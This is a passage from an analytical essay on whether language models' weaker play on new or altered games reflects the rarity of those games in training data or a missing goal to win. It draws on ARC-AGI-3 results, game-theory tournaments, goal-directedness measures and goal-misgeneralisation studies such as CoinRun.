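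The best model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In July, the ARC Prize Foundation's post *Claude Opus 5* reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the program that passes the game to the model and the model's actions back to the game. All these scores come from the semi-private set of 55 games, which the foundation uses to test commercial models.

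The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and summarises the history when it grows too long. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a very large rise.

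### What the early scores measured

The 0.50% score at launch looked like strong evidence that language models fail at anything they haven't read about. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models work well only where the underlying model knows enough about the subject and answers can be checked automatically during training. It claims that human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way.

A test that OpenAI ran in July suggests that the test harness caused much of the failure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness then in use discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest moves once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead, the model's score on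 the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

Both runs used the same model weights and the same games, so the frequency of the games in training text can't explain the difference between the two scores. OpenAI had an obvious interest in this result, and the public games are easier than the private ones. But the foundation later found a similar gap between harnesses when it tested Astra on private games.

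Forgetting might still have hurt performance more in these games because they were new. A model that loses its notes halfway through a chess game can continue from the board because it knows the rules, but in an ARC-AGI-3 game it also loses what it had learned about the rules. Neither OpenAI nor the foundation compared the effect of the settings on familiar and unfamiliar games, so we don't know whether newness made forgetting more harmful, or by how much.

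*DiG-bench* (2026), another benchmark in which models must discover rules, lists visual perception, spatial reasoning and navigation among the confounds in earlier game tests. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation has some evidence that perception wasn't the main obstacle. In a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness built by outside researchers, so it could evidently interpret the grid. In another game it scored 0% with or without that harness.

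Astra wrote notes in its own shorthand, recording each object's position, the rules it had found so far and the sequence of actions it planned. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. A player trying actions more or less at random could not do that, and because the games were private, the model had no published solutions to recall.

### Practice on similar games

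Sceptics can reply that the laboratories may have trained their models on many similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* anticipates this possibility and calls it domain-specific overfitting. A developer could generate thousands of lookalike games, train a model on them and raise its score without making it better at anything else.

The foundation believes that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests, by accident or on purpose. Those tests consist of grid puzzles that models receive as arrays of digits. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the digit 3 green and 6 magenta while solving one. ARC puzzles use these colours, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. The model must have learned the colour code from ARC material in its training data, but this doesn't show how much that material raised its score.

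There is no comparable evidence about Astra. ARC Prize does not discuss what Astra had practised on, and a ban on special preparation is hard to enforce from outside. Keeping the test games private and different from the public ones prevents a model from memorising solutions, but it can't stop a model from practising the general method of pressing each key and noting what changes. If laboratories had started to train for such games, that would explain the rise from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, but so would better reasoning and memory, since models improved on many other tests over the same period.

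If the sceptics are right, Astra had practised finding out rules, but its success is still not recall in the ordinary sense, because it had to find out new rules and use them. The frequency account could be made to fit this success by treating "discover the rules of a small grid game" as the task and assuming that training had made it common. But if the task can be described this broadly after the fact, the account fits any success. It is testable only if someone states in advance which games count as the same task. Even then, practice in reinforcement learning is different from frequency in pretraining text.

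Commercial games released after a model's training offer another check. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. This was a single run of a sequel, and players have written a lot about the first game, so the model may have needed to learn only what had changed.

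### Card games from a generator

A program can generate new games faster than people can write about them. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a generator of two-player betting games, a family that includes simple forms of poker. The generator varies the deck, the order of betting, what each player can see and what happens between rounds. From 2,000 acceptable games, they chose 50 that differed from one another as much as possible, and twelve models played more than 40,000 matches.

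In one of the games, each player is dealt three cards from a deck of eight. Between betting rounds, each player may look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Each King lowers the value of a hand by three. Nobody could have learned the best strategy for this game from text. The model gets the rulebook in its prompt and plays a single deal, with no memory of earlier ones.

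Newer and larger models generally did best. GPT-6 Astra had the highest estimated strength, 0.72 chips per game above the average of the twelve models, though its lead over the next three was within the margin of error. For 27 of the games, the researchers calculated an equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The leading models did as well against this strategy as perfect play would, while weaker ones lost to it. Models also gained about 0.7 chips per game when the prompt disclosed a programmed opponent's strategy, which suggests that they used information specific to the match.

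Shadarevian and colleagues note that a model can't have memorised the solution to a new game but can still draw on general knowledge of betting and bluffing, and they say they want to measure this transfer. Their tournament compares different models on new games, not the same model on new and well-known games of equal difficulty. It can therefore show that novelty doesn't prevent good play, but not whether novelty lowers performance.

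### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

An earlier argument against memorisation used the prisoner's dilemma, one of the most familiar games. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting earns more points whatever the other player does, but if the game is repeated, cooperating can be worthwhile because the other player can retaliate.

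In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against each other and against standard strategies from the literature. Strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. The prompt gave the rules, the match history, the probability that the match would end after each round, and the instruction to maximise total score.

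They argue that remembering the literature would help little here, because the ending was uncertain, some opponents moved at random, and no published study described matches against other language models. They also found that the models played in different styles, which they think unlikely if all were repeating the same texts. When the chance of ending was 10% per round, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated at nearly the same rate, in 85.2% and 87.6% of their moves. When it was 75%, Gemini cooperated in 2.2% of its moves and spread through the population, while GPT-4o mini cooperated in 95.7% and died out.

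Gemini's change of behaviour is what the theory recommends. Against an opponent who cooperates until the first defection and never again, a player who always cooperates expects 3/p points, where p is the chance of ending after each round. One who always defects expects

5 + (1 − p)/p

The two are equal when p is one half. At 10%, cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14, while at 75% the figures are 4 and about 5.3. (This ignores the limit of 30 rounds per match, which makes little difference.)

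But game theory textbooks routinely cover this calculation and advise defecting when few further rounds are expected, so a model could be recalling that advice. It could also recall tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the opponent's last move, which works against opponents that nobody has written about. Changing the opponents and the length of the game rules out recall of a whole match, but not recall of a strategy. Differences in style between models are weak evidence too, since companies train their models differently after pretraining.

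GPT-4o mini was presumably trained on much the same theory but did the opposite of what the theory recommends, so training on text that states a principle is evidently not enough to make a model act on it. However, each tournament ran only once, and these were small models even in 2025. Payne and Alloui-Cros also kept the standard payoffs and the usual letters C and D for the two choices. Describing the game as something else, with new names for the choices and different payoffs ranked in the same order, would make it harder for a model to recognise and would test their argument more directly.

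## Whether a drop on a game variant shows a missing goal

GPT-4o mini may have kept cooperating in short matches of the prisoner's dilemma either because it could not work out that defecting would score higher or because it had that ability and did not use it to raise its score. Both explanations are possible whenever a model plays badly after a rule change, and bad play is evidence of a missing goal only if the model had an ability it did not use.

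### Ability and the use of ability

A capability is what a system can do when set to do it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) provisionally counts a model as capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, is enough to make it do the task well there. By this criterion, GPT-4 was capable of most base-9 addition, since sixteen worked examples in the prompt were enough.

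Goal-directedness is how fully a system uses its capabilities to reach an outcome. A weak chess player who uses everything she knows is more goal-directed than a grandmaster who plays carelessly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) measures this by comparing a model's average score with the score from choosing actions at random and with the best score that a player with the model's capabilities could get.

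GD = (actual − random) / (full use − random)

A value of 1 means the model fully uses its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A value above 1 would mean the researchers had underestimated those capabilities.

It is hard to estimate the score a model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Everitt and colleagues had models stack simulated blocks by typing commands. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. To find out how well the model could measure, the researchers separately asked it to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 towers by a builder that makes estimation errors as large as the model's and always picks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The average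 height of these towers is what the model should achieve if it measures as well as it can.

Most of the eight models fell short, and all eight took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then started building without measuring again.

A model can also fail a task and still score well on this measure. In another task, the models had to plan two towers of nearly equal height and build them while the program sometimes replaced their actions with random ones. No model did this perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the performance predicted from their separate skills. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built almost perfectly when told exactly what to build but did no better than the others on the whole task, so they scored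 lower on goal-directedness.

These models date from early 2025 or earlier and were tested without extended reasoning. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the program's replies instead of waiting for them.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

Researchers can't always test a system's skills separately. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues instead ask how well a goal predicts what the system does. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict its behaviour.

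Their measure compares two ways of predicting the system's actions. One treats every action as equally likely. The other assumes that the system favours actions that serve the goal, and includes a setting for how reliably it does so, which the researchers adjust to fit the behaviour as closely as possible. The score is the improvement in prediction:

score = average log-probability using the goal − average log-probability using chance

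In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese, and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Predicting by chance gives each move a probability of 0.5, so the average is ln 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

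The two measures can score the same mouse differently. Suppose its sense of smell identifies the right side only 80% of the time, and it always goes to the side it identifies. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1, because the mouse does as well as its sense of smell allows. If its sense of smell were perfect but it went to the wrong side a fifth of the time, the formula would give (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The prediction score is 0.19 in both cases. Everitt, who worked on both papers, criticises the earlier approach in the later paper for not separating goal-directedness from capability.

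The prediction score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, a perfect player's score fell because more kinds of behaviour would reach the target. Similarly, good moves in a quiet chess opening are weak evidence that a player has the goal of winning, because few legal moves there do much harm.

MacDermott and colleagues mention in a footnote that their score can be as high when a system avoids a goal as when it pursues it. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the position of the cheese predicts its behaviour just as well. Reversing the winning rule in tic-tac-toe turns every win into a loss, so a player that reliably completes lines would get the same score for the goal of winning under either rule. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when a system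 does worse than chance at the goal. The line-completing player would then get a positive score for winning under the usual rule and a negative score for winning under the reversed rule.

They also warn that a low score indicates a lack of evidence for a goal, not evidence that the goal is absent. The score is also uninformative if the goal concerns only the system's own output, because any fully predictable system can be described as aiming to do exactly what it does. For a language model playing a game, the goal therefore has to concern something beyond the text, such as the result.

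Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any measure of goal-directedness is objective. In a maze with no cheese, every route serves the goal of finding cheese equally well, so a mouse that is searching looks the same as one that is wandering. Goals can also be described in more or less detail, and the same behaviour often fits several descriptions. A tennis player trying to win a match might play the same shots as one trying to win it by a certain margin. They conclude that a goal-directedness score reflects how well a formal model fits a system.

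The same play can fit more than one description of a player's goal, which is a good reason to change the rules of a game. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, trying to win and trying to complete a line of three lead to the same moves, so ordinary play can't show which goal a player has. Reversing the rule so that a line of three loses makes the difference visible, because a player trying to win would then avoid completing a line.

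### Agents that ran past the coin

The idea that an agent lacks a goal if it fails on a variant of its task comes from reinforcement learning on video games, where agents often fail after small changes. Shah and colleagues describe an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This reveals little about the agent's goal, because it no longer showed any skill it could use to pursue one.

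*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to study how well agents cope with levels they weren't trained on. A character starts at the far left, gets past obstacles and collects a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. A program can generate as many levels as researchers want, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on this game with the coin always at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They still avoided enemies and obstacles, so they had kept their skill but were using it for a different goal. When the researchers made the wall at the end passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got that far. It had apparently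 learned to move right, rather than to reach the coin or the wall.

A raw success rate can hide a missing goal. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, repeated the test. Its trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in its path. The paper suggests that the trained agent did slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

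The failure became much less common when Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. What the agent pursued therefore depended on how often the coin was away from the end of the level during training. Since frequency explains why the agent had the wrong goal in this case, it would be odd to treat frequency and goals as alternatives.

Shah and colleagues apply the term goal misgeneralisation only when a model can still do the intended task in the new setting but behaves in a way that fits some other goal. The CoinRun agents meet this description well. A language model that makes illegal moves after a rule change may not, since illegal moves aren't evidence that it can play by the new rules or that it is pursuing another goal.

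### The argument from a rule change

Applied to a language model playing an altered game, the inference has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A player pursuing the win would adapt to a stated change in the rules.
2. The model does not adapt.
3. Therefore, the model was not pursuing the win.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premise about players is false as stated. It does have some theoretical support. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal should keep predicting behaviour when conditions change, while a spurious one predicts it only in familiar conditions. But suppose a club player tries a form of chess in which pawns move diagonally and capture straight ahead, with five seconds per move. She will leave pieces where pawns can take them and sometimes reach for an ordinary pawn move. She knows the new rule and wants to win, but can't work out its consequences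 in time. With an hour per move, she would play much better.

The premise is more plausible if it covers only players who understand the change and can work out its consequences under the conditions of the test. But then the argument also needs evidence that the model could work out those consequences, and a comprehension check tests only whether it understood the change. GPT-4 could always give the starting squares of the swapped knights and bishops, but following those pieces through several moves takes more than knowing where they start.

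A player might also be wrong about the position. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to walk through mazes drawn in text. They trained a classifier to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction placed the model and the goal roughly correctly but got many of the walls wrong. On average, 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been correct in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues attribute these mistakes to an inaccurate picture of the maze, not to a missing goal.

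Some of that agreement must be chance, because there are only four possible moves and more than one may be right. Across all moves, the real maze predicted the model's choices slightly better than the reconstruction did, at about 87% against 83%. Changing the internal activity to move the goal or the agent also had an effect only when the researchers did it in every layer at once, so the evidence that the model acts on this picture is incomplete. But the possibility is serious for chess, where a model that misreads a scattered position could choose a terrible move even if its goal is still to win.

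The premise that the model does not adapt is also usually too strong, because on most altered tasks models do worse than usual but better than chance. Such a result could at most support the conclusion that the model pursued the goal weakly or only some of the time.

Default-rule errors look like better evidence for the argument because a model that makes them seems to be continuing out of habit, but people who have a goal also act out of habit. Everitt and colleagues note that psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour by whether the behaviour depends on the value of its outcome. One test is to make a reward worthless and see whether an animal keeps working for it, and reversing the winning rule of a game is much the same test. However, a habitual error can occur even when the goal is present. A driver in a borrowed car may turn on the wipers when she means to signal,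 then try the other lever because she still wants to signal. A single answer or move gives a model no chance to correct itself in this way, so whole games would be more informative.

Drops also occur on tasks where there is nothing to win, which weakens the argument. GPT-4 did far worse at a cipher shift of 2 than at a shift of 3, and it was poor at judging whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops swapped places. Not wanting to win can't explain either result. If rarity explains them, it could well explain a similar drop in an altered game. Anyone who proposes a missing goal as well needs to find something that rarity doesn't explain.

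The cipher results also count against the broader claim that the model pursues neither wins nor correct answers. The instructions for the two shifts differ by only one number, so the model would have to pursue correct answers at shift 3 and stop at shift 2. Even if it did, the goal would disappear exactly when the task became rare, so rarity would still explain the drop.

### When common moves take the place of a goal

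A defender of the argument can accept all this and reply that the two explanations are compatible. A program could store every position from a large collection of master games, along with the move the master played, and move at random in any other position. It would play well for a while in ordinary chess and badly in a variant. Frequency would explain the drop, because positions from the variant are not in the store. But the program would also lack the goal of winning, because all it does is copy stored moves or move at random.

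Langosco and colleagues describe a similar case in a small grid world. They compared a policy that had memorised a path to its goal with one that always walked to the square where the goal used to be. From each policy's movements, they calculated the probability that it was a goal-seeking agent rather than a fixed device. The probability was more than 99.9% for the policy that walked to the old location and about 7% for the one that had memorised a path, which got stuck when it started somewhere else. The researchers specified both behaviours themselves, so this tested their method and not a trained system. But it shows that, under one formal account of goals, memorising a path and failing elsewhere is a sign that there is no goal.

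The reply draws on the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what problem a system solves (the computational level) and how it solves it. Explanations at different levels can both be true, just as a calculator can be adding while current flows through its circuits. On this view, the missing goal concerns what problem the model is solving, and its reliance on common moves concerns how it chooses.

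But the frequency account also belongs to Marr's computational level, where McCoy and colleagues place their analysis because it concerns the problem a model is trained to solve. Their account therefore includes a view about goals, in the sense of what training demands. A trained system may still pursue something other than what training rewarded, as the CoinRun agents did. Next-word training doesn't guarantee that a model is indifferent to winning, either. Strong players usually choose moves that help them win, so a model could learn to predict the moves in their game records by working out which ones help.

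"The model plays what is common" and "the model is not trying to win" may or may not be competing explanations, depending on what the model would do if it could work out the right move. If it plays the common move even in positions where it can tell, when asked, that the move loses, then its choice seems unconnected to the result of the game, and both explanations describe the same fact.

If the model instead chooses moves for their results but misjudges those results in rare positions, as the club player did with her strange pawns, then frequency explains the drop and the claim about a missing goal is false. In this case, the two explanations conflict. GPT-5's moves in scattered chess positions fit this case fairly well, since they improved a great deal when it reasoned for longer.

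Rarity and a missing goal are also competing explanations if the model is pursuing something else for reasons unrelated to rarity. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may train models to give short answers and finish quickly, which could conflict with careful play. A model that puts brevity and speed ahead of careful play should underperform in ordinary games too.

The difference can be hard to see in practice. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each expression had exactly two unknowns, so every dialogue included questions about their values. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, although they had instructed it in the prompt to give the answer once it knew all the values. They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. One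 could equally say that a question was the most probable continuation, because every sample contained one. Their definition allows both descriptions, since it requires only that behaviour fits a goal, not that the model represents the goal internally. The descriptions would conflict only if they predicted different behaviour, for example if a model with the goal would find another way to ask when the usual wording was forbidden.

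A learned association can also distract a model that is otherwise pursuing its goal. Another of Arghal and colleagues' mazes had a key but no door, so the key was useless. GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%, and three-quarters of its few wasted moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal, it took the one with the key about two-thirds of the time. The researchers conjecture that the model had learned from its training that keys mean progress in games. They also rotated and reflected ordinary mazes and swapped the start with the goal, none of which significantly affected performance. The model's behaviour therefore seems to depend mostly on the goal, though keys also influence it. A drop of a few points on a game variant could easily come from a distraction of this kind.

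### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what to expect in three cases: the model has the goal of winning but is less skilled because the variant is rare, it lacks the goal for a reason unrelated to rarity, or it plays common moves instead of pursuing the goal.

| Test | Rarity weakens the skill | Goal missing for another reason | Common moves replace the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and common variants of equal difficulty | Worse on the rare one | About the same on both | Worse on the rare one |
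| Default-rule errors | More than chance, where the model can't work out the new answer | About as many as chance predicts | More than chance, even where it can work out the new answer |
| Practice examples | Smaller drop, and better component skills | Little effect | Smaller drop, with little change in component skills |
| Score compared with what the component skills predict | No shortfall | Shortfall in ordinary games as well | Shortfall mainly in rare variants |

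Lower scores on rarer variants are evidence against a goal that is missing for reasons unrelated to rarity, but they don't distinguish the other two cases. For instance, GPT-4 did better in base 8 than in base 9, which would happen in either case. An excess of default-rule errors doesn't distinguish them either, unless researchers also know whether the model could have worked out the right answer. The closest evidence of that ability comes from reasoning models that stated a puzzle's altered condition and then gave the usual solution, though stating a condition is easier than reasoning from it. The prediction for a goal missing for an unrelated reason is also a little uncertain here, because a model that was mainly trying to finish quickly might give the usual answer if that was the first one it reached.

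Practice examples can teach a model a skill or prompt it to use one it already has. Rada and Lisý had GPT-5 nano review its moves after each game of tic-tac-toe and write down strategic rules for later games. Its play against a perfect opponent improved substantially with no change to its weights. The reviews might have taught it something about tic-tac-toe, or just reminded it to look for threats. Testing how well it could spot threats before and after the reviews would help distinguish these explanations.

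Encouragement is another possible test, since it should help most when a player has the skill but isn't making the effort. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it built taller towers, but they were still well short of the height its measuring skill predicted. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse. This looks like an effect on motivation, but a system that only continued text might respond the same way, because in ordinary text careful work is more likely to follow encouragement than discouragement.

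### Calculating a shortfall

The comparison with component skills is the most informative test in the table, and a simple version needs only multiplication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher changes a rule of chess and tests a model on three skills under the new rule. It keeps track of the board correctly 90% of the time, lists the legal moves correctly 80% of the time, and picks a good move from a correct list 95% of the time. If a good move requires all three, and errors in one skill are independent of errors in the others, the model should find a good move with probability

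0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.68

If the model finds one in 66% of positions, the shortfall is 2 percentage points. In a test of 100 positions, chance could move the result by about 9 points in either direction, so a missing goal isn't needed to explain the shortfall. If the model finds one in only 40%, the shortfall is 28 points, far more than chance would produce.

If random play would find a good move 20% of the time, Everitt and colleagues' formula converts these results to a goal-directedness of about 0.95 for a score of 66% and about 0.41 for a score of 40%.

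The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a confusing position probably makes every skill worse at once. If the errors overlapped as much as possible, the prediction would rise to 0.80, the accuracy of the weakest skill, and a score of 66% would fall 0.14 short. If no two errors fell in the same position, the prediction would be 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.65. A score of 40% therefore leaves at least 0.25 unexplained however the errors overlap, but whether 66% falls short depends on how much they overlap. The researcher can avoid the problem by testing all three skills on the same positions and counting those where the model gets all three right. A lucky guess can also produce a good move after an error, which would raise the prediction somewhat.

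Even a large shortfall may have causes other than a missing goal. The model might plan badly, failing to work out how to combine its skills. Everitt and colleagues checked for this by reading their models' reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, although on some tasks they needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best. Longer tasks also give a model more text to keep track of, but the researchers checked that this did not explain their results. In an altered game, a model might also assume the changed rule is a mistake, as some models did with altered puzzles, or run out of room for its answer.

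Testing a skill separately also prompts the model to use it. A model asked to list the legal moves will list them, but a model asked for the best move may not. GPT-4 showed something like this in base-9 addition, where it scored well below what its ability to carry allowed until it was given worked examples. Addition doesn't involve winning, so a similar shortfall in an altered game could also come from failing to use a skill the model has, whether or not it has the goal of winning.

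The calculation can also miss a lack of goal-directedness, because it assumes that a short, separate test requires less goal-directedness than the whole task. If a model were equally careless on both, the test would underestimate its skill, and its score on the game would match the prediction.

To tell the three cases apart, a researcher would need to make this comparison for an ordinary game, a fairly common variant and a rare one. If no game showed a shortfall, the drop would come from weaker skills. A similar shortfall in all three would suggest that the model had some other aim or general trouble combining its skills. A shortfall mainly in the rare variant would mean that the model has the skills but fails to use them when the game is unfamiliar, as one would expect if common moves had replaced the goal. No published study seems to have made this comparison for an altered game.
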